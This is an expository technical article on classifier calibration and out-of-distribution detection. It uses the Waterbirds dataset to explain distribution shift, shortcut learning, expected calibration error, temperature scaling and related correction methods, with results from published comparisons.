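# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection as checks on classifier generalisation

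## Three ways a classifier can fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label a message as spam or not spam, or a chest scan as showing pneumonia or not. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks trained on many labelled examples, and they give a probability with every answer. Confidence calibration adjusts those probabilities until they match how often the answers are right. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that do not resemble the training examples, so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them. Engineers use both to check generalisation, which means being right on inputs outside the training set. Those inputs may come from the same source as the training examples or from a changed one, which is much harder to handle.

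### From picture to prediction

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of water or land. According to *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

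The network works in two stages, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write as a feature extractor followed by a classification layer. The feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features. Nobody specifies what they stand for; training settles that. The classification layer combines the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

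$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a logit of 3 for waterbird and 1 for landbird. Then the probability of waterbird is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, about 0.88, and the probability of landbird is about 0.12. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here waterbird, and the confidence is that probability, 0.88.

The softmax output depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of −5 and −7 give the same 0.88, although both scores are far lower. The probabilities of the two birds must sum to one, which leaves no entry for "neither". Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argues that a model should signal "I don't know" when it cannot make a correct prediction. A plain softmax over two classes can at best give each about 0.5, which is also its output for a bird that could be either kind.

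### What held-out accuracy supports

Engineers usually test a classifier by splitting the labelled pictures at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, that is, the same mix of birds, backgrounds, cameras and weather. Therefore, if the classifier gets 3% of 10,000 held-out pictures wrong, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one) gives 95% confidence that its error rate over the whole distribution is at most about 4.2%.

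The argument holds only if every future picture comes from the same distribution as the test pictures. It gives no estimate of the error rate on pictures from elsewhere, and adding test pictures from that distribution does not help.

Data can change in several ways, and notation makes their names easier to keep apart. Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, $p(x)$ is how often each picture appears, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance of each label given the picture.

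Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The birds might now be photographed at dusk, but a duck is still a waterbird. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of everyday objects and then used on paintings of them.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in how common the classes are, $p(y)$, while the distribution of pictures within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. An example would be moving the classifier from a reserve with equal numbers of both kinds of bird to a harbour where nine birds in ten are waterbirds. Label shift also changes the correct confidence. If a blurred picture is equally likely given either class, the classifier's confidence that it shows a waterbird should be 0.5 at the reserve and 0.9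 at the harbour.

In a new-class shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the network can choose from. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts unseen classes as a form of label shift, but the two are worth separating because every label the network can give an input from a new class is wrong.

The last kind is a change in the relation between one feature and the label. Liu and colleagues define it by comparing settings, which they call environments. The probability of the label given some feature $Z(x)$ differs between two environments, while its probability given another feature $C(x)$ is the same in all of them. Suppose there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. If each appears on land and water in the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the images with a water background show a waterbird.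 If birds and backgrounds are mixed evenly, half of them do. The shape of the beak and claws has the same relation to the label in both environments, so it is called a stable feature. The background is called a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but may not where the classifier will be used.

These kinds of shift overlap more than their names suggest. As long as the bird is clearly visible, the whole picture determines the label regardless of the background, so $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same when the backgrounds change. This is covariate shift by the definition above. But $p(y \mid \text{background})$ changes a great deal, so a classifier that relies on the background will do worse. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, as it would if ornithologists moved a species from one list to the other. "Out-of-distribution" covers all of these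 cases, so the term is not very informative unless one also specifies what has changed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed changing data, an old topic in statistics, as a safety problem. They worried about low accuracy that nobody notices. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence, and a medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor looks at the case. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted models that often perform well under a changed distribution, and some signal when they perform badly. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish preventing failures from detecting the ones that remain. Research on calibration and out-of-distribution detection is mostly about providing a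 signal when a model performs badly.

### An ambiguous bird

Suppose a picture shows a bird in fog with its back to the camera. Of pictures this unclear, 60% show waterbirds and 40% show landbirds. A classifier that outputs waterbird with confidence 0.98 is overconfident.

The classifier chose the best label available, but its confidence of 0.98 is too high. Someone who took that figure at face value would expect two mistakes in a hundred such pictures and get forty. Nobody can tell from the picture whether the answer for this particular bird is wrong, and it may well be right. Even the label in the dataset may be doubtful, since people assigned it and, as Valdenegro-Toro points out, human labels can be ambiguous or mistaken.

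Calibration is the check for this failure. It compares confidence with accuracy over many predictions, commonly using a single number called the expected calibration error, and then corrects the confidence. Li and colleagues stress that uncertainty about which listed class an input belongs to is separate from uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. The training data included foggy birds, so a detector that rejected this picture as unfamiliar would also be making a mistake.

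### A boat

A classifier can label an image of a boat on a lake as a waterbird. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) give this example in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they also report that networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset classified 93.9% of water scenes without a bird as waterbirds.

This answer is wrong at any confidence, because the boat is neither kind of bird. Lowering the figure from 0.97 to 0.5 would make the answer less misleading, but it would still imply that the boat is one bird or the other. Training only required the network to learn features that separate the two kinds of bird, so it had no reason to learn what distinguishes birds from boats. Li and colleagues make the same point about a cat-and-dog classifier, which may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish cats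 from dogs.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch the boat. A detector scores each picture and rejects those below a threshold, which engineers typically set so that about 95% of familiar pictures pass. Ideally, the boat scores below the threshold and the system withholds the classifier's answer.

Jaeger and colleagues stress that being unfamiliar and being misclassified are different properties. A classifier may correctly label a cartoon duck that is unlike anything in its training set, and it may mislabel an ordinary photograph. The boat is easy to judge because it is both unfamiliar and certain to be misclassified.

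### A waterbird on water

A classifier correctly outputs waterbird for a photo of a duck on a lake. But the network based this output on the lake, and it would output landbird if someone pasted the same duck onto a forest floor.

Today's answer is correct, but it comes from a faulty rule, which will lower accuracy only when the link between birds and backgrounds changes. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures like those in the training set, 50% where backgrounds are evenly mixed, and 5% if the pairing were reversed. Real networks also use the bird, so they lose less accuracy, but the loss can still be large. The standard network of Sagawa and colleagues was right on 97.3% of test pictures on average and on 60.0% in its worst combination of bird and background.

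*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many such cases and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution but fail on data that differ from it systematically. One network could recognise cows, but failed when they were on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

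Their toy experiment shows why an ordinary test misses this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on any test set with the same layout, so a high score there doesn't show which rule the network learned. The network was reduced to guessing only when the researchers broke the pattern of positions, which showed that it had relied on position. More data of the same kind would not have helped. Large datasets also contain shortcuts, many of them from ordinary facts about the world, such as that cows graze on grass.

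Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on where the classifier will be used. Water is real evidence of a waterbird, and for a camera fixed above one lake it might remain so for years. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging. But anyone who plans to use the classifier elsewhere needs to find out which rule it has learned. Neither check was designed for that, since calibration compares confidence with accuracy and out-of-distribution detection compares inputs with the training data. The direct test is to collect pictures in which the bird and background don't match and see how the classifier labels them.

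### What certifying generalisation would require

To certify that a classifier generalises is to name a set of conditions and give grounds for a bound on its error in all of them. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of distributions the classifier may meet, the claim has the form

$$\text{error of the classifier on } Q \;\le\; \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } Q \text{ in } \mathcal{Q}$$

A held-out test supports this claim when $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the training distribution alone. A stronger claim needs a larger set, and someone has to specify what it contains. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is already working on this as it develops guidelines for certifying AI-based systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) identifies *operational design domain* as one of the central definitions. The term refers to the conditions under which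 the learned component must work as expected.

One way to name the set is by distance from the training distribution. Theorists have long tried to bound error on new data by error on old data plus some measure of the shift, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still pursues that aim. Weber and colleagues derived a bound of this type that works for any classifier, whatever its internals. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance $\rho$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the error on the training distribution is $\varepsilon_P$, then for a small enough $\rho$ the error on any distribution within that distance is at most

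$$\varepsilon_P + 2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon_P(1-\varepsilon_P)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2\varepsilon_P)$$

With an error of 3% and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 9.6%. For the birds, the shift that matters is from 95% matching backgrounds to an even mix, with equal numbers of both birds throughout. Its distance is about 0.39, which raises the bound to 45%, barely better than guessing. However, this particular shift could raise the error to at most 30%. Mismatched pictures make up 5% of the training distribution, so if every error fell on them, the classifier would get 60% of them wrong, and raising their share to one half would give an error of 30%. The bound is looser because it must also hold for every other shift of the same size.

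It also requires a value for $\rho$, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating that distance from data as largely an open problem. Assuming pure covariate shift would in principle allow an estimate from unlabelled pictures, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls that assumption very strong and untestable, since confirming it would require the labels that are missing at the new site.

Sagawa and colleagues instead define the set as every possible mixture of known groups. The birds form four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and the worst error over all mixtures is the error in the worst group. This gives a much tighter claim about changed backgrounds but no claim about dusk, paintings or boats. The method works only if someone has thought of the background beforehand and there are enough pictures of the rare pairings. With 100 held-out pictures of waterbirds on land,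 the Hoeffding margin for that group is about 12 percentage points, ten times the margin for 10,000 pictures.

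## How confidence is measured and corrected

Overconfidence like the 0.98 for the foggy bird shows only over many predictions, so every method below needs a set of labelled pictures.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{p}$ for the confidence and $y$ for the correct label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

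$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. This depends on the distribution the pictures come from, so a classifier can be calibrated on pictures from the reserve but miscalibrated on pictures from the harbour.

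This definition covers only the class the classifier picks. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of calibration methods, distinguishes it from full calibration, in which every probability in the output matches the frequency of its class. Suppose a three-class model outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for each of a hundred pictures, of which 60 belong to the first class, 10 to the second and 30 to the third. The 0.6 is correct, but the other two probabilities are each off by 0.2. Most published figures are for the weaker, top-class version.

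A finite test set can't measure calibration exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. The usual solution is to group predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0.60 to 0.65, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may affect only a few predictions.

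The expected calibration error, or ECE, weights each gap by the size of its bin. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf the average confidence.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.65. It gets 51 of the 60 right, which is 85%, and 24 of the 40, which is 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

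Here the classifier is overconfident in both bins, and the ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (0.83) and its overall accuracy (0.75). If it instead got 28 of the 40 predictions in the lower bin right, it would be underconfident there by 0.05. The ECE would still be 0.08, but average confidence would exceed accuracy by only 0.04, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the averages. The formula takes absolute values bin by bin to prevent this cancellation between bins. Errors can still cancel within a bin, and the result depends somewhat on the number of bins.

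### Temperature scaling

The most common correction starts from a trained network and a held-out set of labelled pictures from the same distribution as the training data. The pictures must be new to the network because a large network gets almost all of its training pictures right, which would make its high confidence look justified. The engineer runs the network once on the held-out set and stores the logits. The network does not change after that.

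Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A three-class model with logits (4, 1, 0) has a softmax confidence of $e^4/(e^4+e^1+e^0)$, or 0.94, in the first class. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives (2, 0.5, 0) and lowers the confidence to 0.74. Very high temperatures would bring it close to one third, where all three classes are equally likely. Temperatures below 1 raise the confidence, which would be 0.997 at a temperature of 0.5. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

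The standard choice of $T$ is the value that minimises the log loss on the held-out set. The log loss is the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the earlier example, 60% of the foggy pictures show waterbirds. A model that answers waterbird with confidence 0.98 on all of them has an average log loss of 1.58. One that answers with confidence 0.60 has an average log loss of 0.67, the lowest that any single confidence can achieve on these pictures.

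Suppose the 100 predictions in the earlier example come from a two-class model. A temperature of 1.70 would reduce the upper group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85, and a temperature of 1.53 would reduce the lower group's from 0.65 to 0.60. Fitting a single temperature to all the predictions by minimising the log loss gives 1.69, close to the value for the upper group, which is larger. The two confidences become 0.85 and 0.59, and the ECE drops from 0.08 to less than 0.005.

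A single temperature works here because both groups need about the same correction. In the variant where the lower group gets 28 of 40 answers right, that group's confidence needs to be raised from 0.65 to 0.70. The best single temperature, 1.59, lowers it to 0.60 instead, which doubles the gap between the group's confidence and its accuracy to 0.10. Whether temperature scaling is enough depends on whether a network's confidence errs in the same direction throughout.

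Mattei and Loureiro (2026) derived several elementary properties of the method in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. The log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum a search finds is the global one. There is exactly one best temperature as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit would make every answer completely certain. This is a hazard with small held-out sets, where a perfect score may be luck. Two remedies are to forbid temperatures below 1 and to smooth the fit slightly.

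Raising the temperature provably spreads the probabilities for a given picture more evenly, by essentially any reasonable measure of spread. Among all distributions with a chosen entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty), the rescaled one is the closest to the original output. These results do not carry over to averages across pictures, where a higher temperature can change each class's overall share of probability in unexpected ways.

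Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same multiplier to test whether a set of yes-or-no forecasts was calibrated. A language model's temperature setting applies the same operation to its choice of next word, although users mostly set it by hand to vary the text.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, tried an even simpler rule, choosing the temperature at which average confidence on the held-out set equals accuracy. Across eight pairings of network and dataset, the two rules gave nearly the same ECE and temperatures, with all temperatures between 1.07 and 2.28. For one 56-layer network, the temperatures were 1.73 and 1.79, and the ECE fell from 14% to 2.6% and 2.2% respectively. Most of the benefit on these datasets therefore came from removing an average excess of confidence,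 and little of it depended on the log loss in particular.

### More flexible corrections

Platt scaling (1999) applies to two-class models. It replaces the model's single logit $z$ with $az + b$, fitting $a$ and $b$ on held-out data. The multiplier $a$ rescales the logit as a temperature does. The offset $b$ can correct an overall bias towards one class, and can also change some predictions.

Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each new confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, without fitting a formula. In the example above, every 0.95 would become 0.85 and every 0.65 would become 0.60. The method can fit any pattern of miscalibration, but it needs a lot of data per bin. An accuracy of 60% measured on 40 predictions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the change from 0.65 to 0.60 could easily be noise.

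Isotonic regression also replaces probabilities with observed frequencies, but it chooses the bin boundaries from the data and ensures that the corrected value never falls as the original rises. Suppose three equally large groups have confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and accuracies of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.65. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges those two and assigns both their average accuracy, 0.70.

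With more than two classes, engineers usually apply these binning methods to each class separately, as "this class or any other", and then rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Correcting each class separately can change which class has the highest probability, so it may reduce accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also generalised Platt scaling to many classes directly. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so $z_k$ becomes $a_k z_k + b_k$. Matrix scaling replaces the list of logits $\mathbf{z}$ with $W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix, so the corrected score for one class can depend on the logits of all the others. This might help if, say, a network confuses ducks with geese in a consistent way. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $W$ has $1/T$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero.

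Vector scaling is more flexible than temperature scaling, but it can change the predicted class. If it doubles the first logit and leaves the second alone, logits of (1, 1.5) become (2, 1.5), and the prediction switches from the second class to the first. Mattei and Loureiro showed that any linear correction that never changes a predicted class gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling. A more flexible method that preserves every prediction therefore has to be nonlinear.

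### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues tested these methods on six image datasets and several collections of news articles and film reviews. They fitted each correction on a held-out set and measured ECE on a separate test set, using 15 bins of equal width. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes, with 5,000 held out for fitting. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and Birds has 200 species. Most of the image networks were ResNets and related designs, which are many-layered convolutional networks (networks that scan a picture with small filters). The number after a network's name is its depth in layers.

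| ECE (%) | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| ResNet-50, Birds | 9.19 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
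| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |

Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. Histogram binning did slightly better for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, but temperature scaling never did badly on images. On text, the methods performed more similarly.

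Vector scaling can reproduce temperature scaling at any temperature, so it could have improved on it. In practice, its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it amounted to temperature scaling with a little added noise. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional.

The matrix scaling column shows what happens when a correction has too many parameters for its data. With $K$ classes, matrix scaling has $K(K+1)$ parameters. That is 110 for CIFAR-10, where the method worked well, but 10,100 for CIFAR-100, about twice the number of held-out pictures. With that many parameters, the correction can fit patterns that occur by chance in those 5,000 pictures and do not recur in the test set, such as a few trucks with a high score for "wolf". The result on CIFAR-100 was worse than no correction. For ImageNet the matrix would have about a million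 parameters.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that plain matrix scaling raised the test log loss of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 by 35. An image whose correct class gets a probability of one in a million has a log loss of only about 14, so the corrected model must have been almost certain of many wrong answers.

They also argue that a single temperature is too simple in principle, because even for two classes with bell-shaped distributions of different widths, the ideal correction contains the square of the logit. Their method first applies temperature scaling, then fits a full matrix with penalties on every departure from the temperature-scaled solution. The penalties grow with the number of classes and shrink as the held-out set grows, so with little data the method stays close to plain temperature scaling. For strong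 image networks on CIFAR-100, the gain over a single temperature was small. On the ResNet-110, the method lowered log loss by 0.608, against 0.602 for temperature scaling alone. The gain was larger for LeNet-5, a much weaker network, where the figures were 0.273 and 0.134.

The *CalArena* comparison covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. Berta and colleagues ranked the methods mainly by Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. The penalised matrix method ranked first on average for problems with several classes. Smooth corrections generally beat binning, which assigns the same probability to predictions that should have different ones. On two-class problems with tabular data, one form of histogram binning gave the largest improvement in ECE but the worst change in Brier score. On ImageNet, where the matrix methods were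 too slow to run, temperature scaling and its close variants ranked highest.

### Why the networks were overconfident

Studies from 2005 had found neural networks to be well calibrated on two-class problems, so the 2017 results of Guo and colleagues were surprising. They looked for the cause by varying one aspect of training at a time. ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), or weakened weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Accuracy often improved at the same time. They did not claim to have shown that these changes caused the miscalibration.

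One explanation for overconfidence is that networks train on log loss, which keeps falling as confidence in a correct answer rises. A correct answer has a loss of 0.105 at confidence 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly, further training mostly raises its confidence. It still misclassifies some new pictures, with the same high confidence.

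A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 fits this account. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the test set got worse. Overfitting had made its probabilities less accurate without harming its choice of class, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) states the same idea as an inequality. The ECE on test data is at most the ECE on training data plus the difference between the two. A network that is right on every training picture with confidence 0.99 has a training ECE of 0.01. If its test ECE is 0.15, the difference accounts for 0.14 of that, so explaining the test ECE mostly means explaining why the network behaves differently on new pictures.

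### Newer and larger networks

The 2017 results suggested that as new generations of networks became more accurate, their confidence would become less trustworthy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, using 180 image models from 16 families. They found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Two of the best, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions.

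Within most model families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, and clearly lower error. The differences in calibration between families were larger, and changing model size did not remove them. At equal accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, regardless of size. The families ranked the same after temperature scaling, so average overconfidence in some of them does not fully explain the ranking.

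The amount of training data did not explain it either. Many of these models first train on a large general collection of pictures, which is called pretraining, and then on the task itself. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures, and found ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. By elimination, the researchers pointed to architecture as a major factor, but they had no direct experiment showing which part of it matters.

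"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so its figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are not directly comparable with those in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017). Changing the number of bins can even reverse the apparent relation between ECE and accuracy. The 2021 paper's comparison between model families is more reliable, because log loss and Brier score gave largely the same results.

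Minderer and colleagues then tested the models on changed inputs, including ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and similar damage at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose, but calibration worsened more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than in the other families. The effect of size also reversed, with larger models in most families better calibrated than smaller ones on badly damaged pictures, especially after temperature scaling.

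Other tests used newly collected photographs, drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes, and photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ordinary pictures also did so on these sets, and more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This is encouraging for someone choosing between models, but a model can keep its rank while its ECE rises considerably.

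They also asked how much these differences matter in practice. In their scenario, a system can decline to answer at a fixed cost, for example by passing a scan to a doctor. They compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. The more accurate model had the lower total cost unless the system declined more than about 70% of cases. A small advantage in calibration rarely makes up for a large advantage in accuracy, at least when costs take this form.

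### Underconfidence in pretrained models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer pretrained image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were more accurate but had a higher ECE. They were underconfident rather than overconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038.

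This kind of error was easy to correct. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt to 0.016 and that of the Vision Transformer to 0.021, so ConvNeXt ended up slightly better calibrated despite having the higher ECE before correction. A high uncorrected ECE is therefore a poor guide to how good a model's confidence can become. These gains were measured on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and they shrink or even reverse when the pictures change severely.

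Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Newer models differ from older ones in architecture, pretraining and regularisation all at once. One plausible contributor is mixup, a training technique that blends two pictures and their labels. If a training picture is 70% duck and 30% sparrow, the target is 0.7 for duck and 0.3 for sparrow, and training on many such targets discourages outputs near 1. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025), stronger mixing made confidence drop rapidly until the networks became underconfident.

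Underconfidence also occurs in medical imaging. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports it for a Vision Transformer and a ResNet-50 that classify brain scans by tumour type. The fitted temperature averaged 0.62, which raises confidence, whereas every temperature in the 2023 comparison by Clarté and colleagues was above 1. The ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.020 for the Vision Transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the ResNet-50.

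Calibration rankings from ImageNet do not carry over to medical images. On ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, Hekler and colleagues found that the convolutional models were better calibrated than the transformers, and that temperature scaling was more reliable than the flexible methods that had beaten it on ImageNet. Temperature scaling may have an advantage here because it fits only one parameter and medical datasets are often small. The smallest in this study had 780 images.

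Other corrections have left larger errors. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), isotonic regression lowered the ECE of all nine models tested on photographs of the retina. But the ECE of one version of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained model, fell only from 0.114 to 0.072, and on a dataset from another source it fell only from 0.174 to 0.142. Another version's Brier score got worse on that second dataset.

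Language models can be poorly calibrated when they answer questions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models on seven sets of questions. The average ECE was 0.163 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 0.116 for one with 30 billion and 0.256 for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. On one set of trivia questions, the Gemma model was right 53% of the time with an ECE of 0.41, so it was almost certainly overconfident. Calibration was worst in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers it produces. Mattei and Loureiro describe the same pattern in earlier research, where language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining but both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can undo that calibration.

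## What a good calibration score leaves out

A classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and be of little use, even when every new picture comes from the training distribution. Suppose 70% of the pictures show waterbirds and the rest show landbirds, and a classifier ignores its input and always answers waterbird with confidence 0.7. It is right 70% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy and its ECE is zero. But every picture gets the same probability, so nobody can use the output to find the landbirds or to decide which pictures an expert should check.

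The same trick works on a strong network. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) kept the classes that a Vision Transformer predicted on ImageNet but replaced every confidence with the model's overall accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. They split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes and tested the result on 40,000 new images.

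| | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 85.14 | 9.42 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant is the best method in the table if we judge only by accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else. Log loss and Brier score reveal the problem, although log loss exaggerates it. About 1.03 of the constant's log loss of 1.45 comes from splitting the leftover probability among the other 999 classes, which is unrelated to the confidence in the predicted class.

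### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows what the constant predictor lacks. With two classes, let $s$ be the predicted probability of waterbird, and let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. The score is the average of $(s-y)^2$. (The table above sums over all classes, which would double the value for two.)

Take all the pictures with the same $s$, and let $c$ be the share of them that show waterbirds. Their average score is $(s-c)^2 + c(1-c)$. The first part comes from stating the wrong probability, and the second would remain if the probability were right. Over all pictures, the average of $c(1-c)$ equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the variance of $c$, where $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of waterbirds. Therefore

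$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-\bar{y})^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A lower Brier score is better. The reliability term is a squared calibration error, so it should also be low, despite its name. Resolution should be high, because it measures how well the predictions separate pictures that are likely to show waterbirds from pictures that are not. The uncertainty term depends only on the data.

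| Predicted probability of waterbird | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.98 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.288 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for three quarters of pictures, 0.1 for the rest, both correct | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

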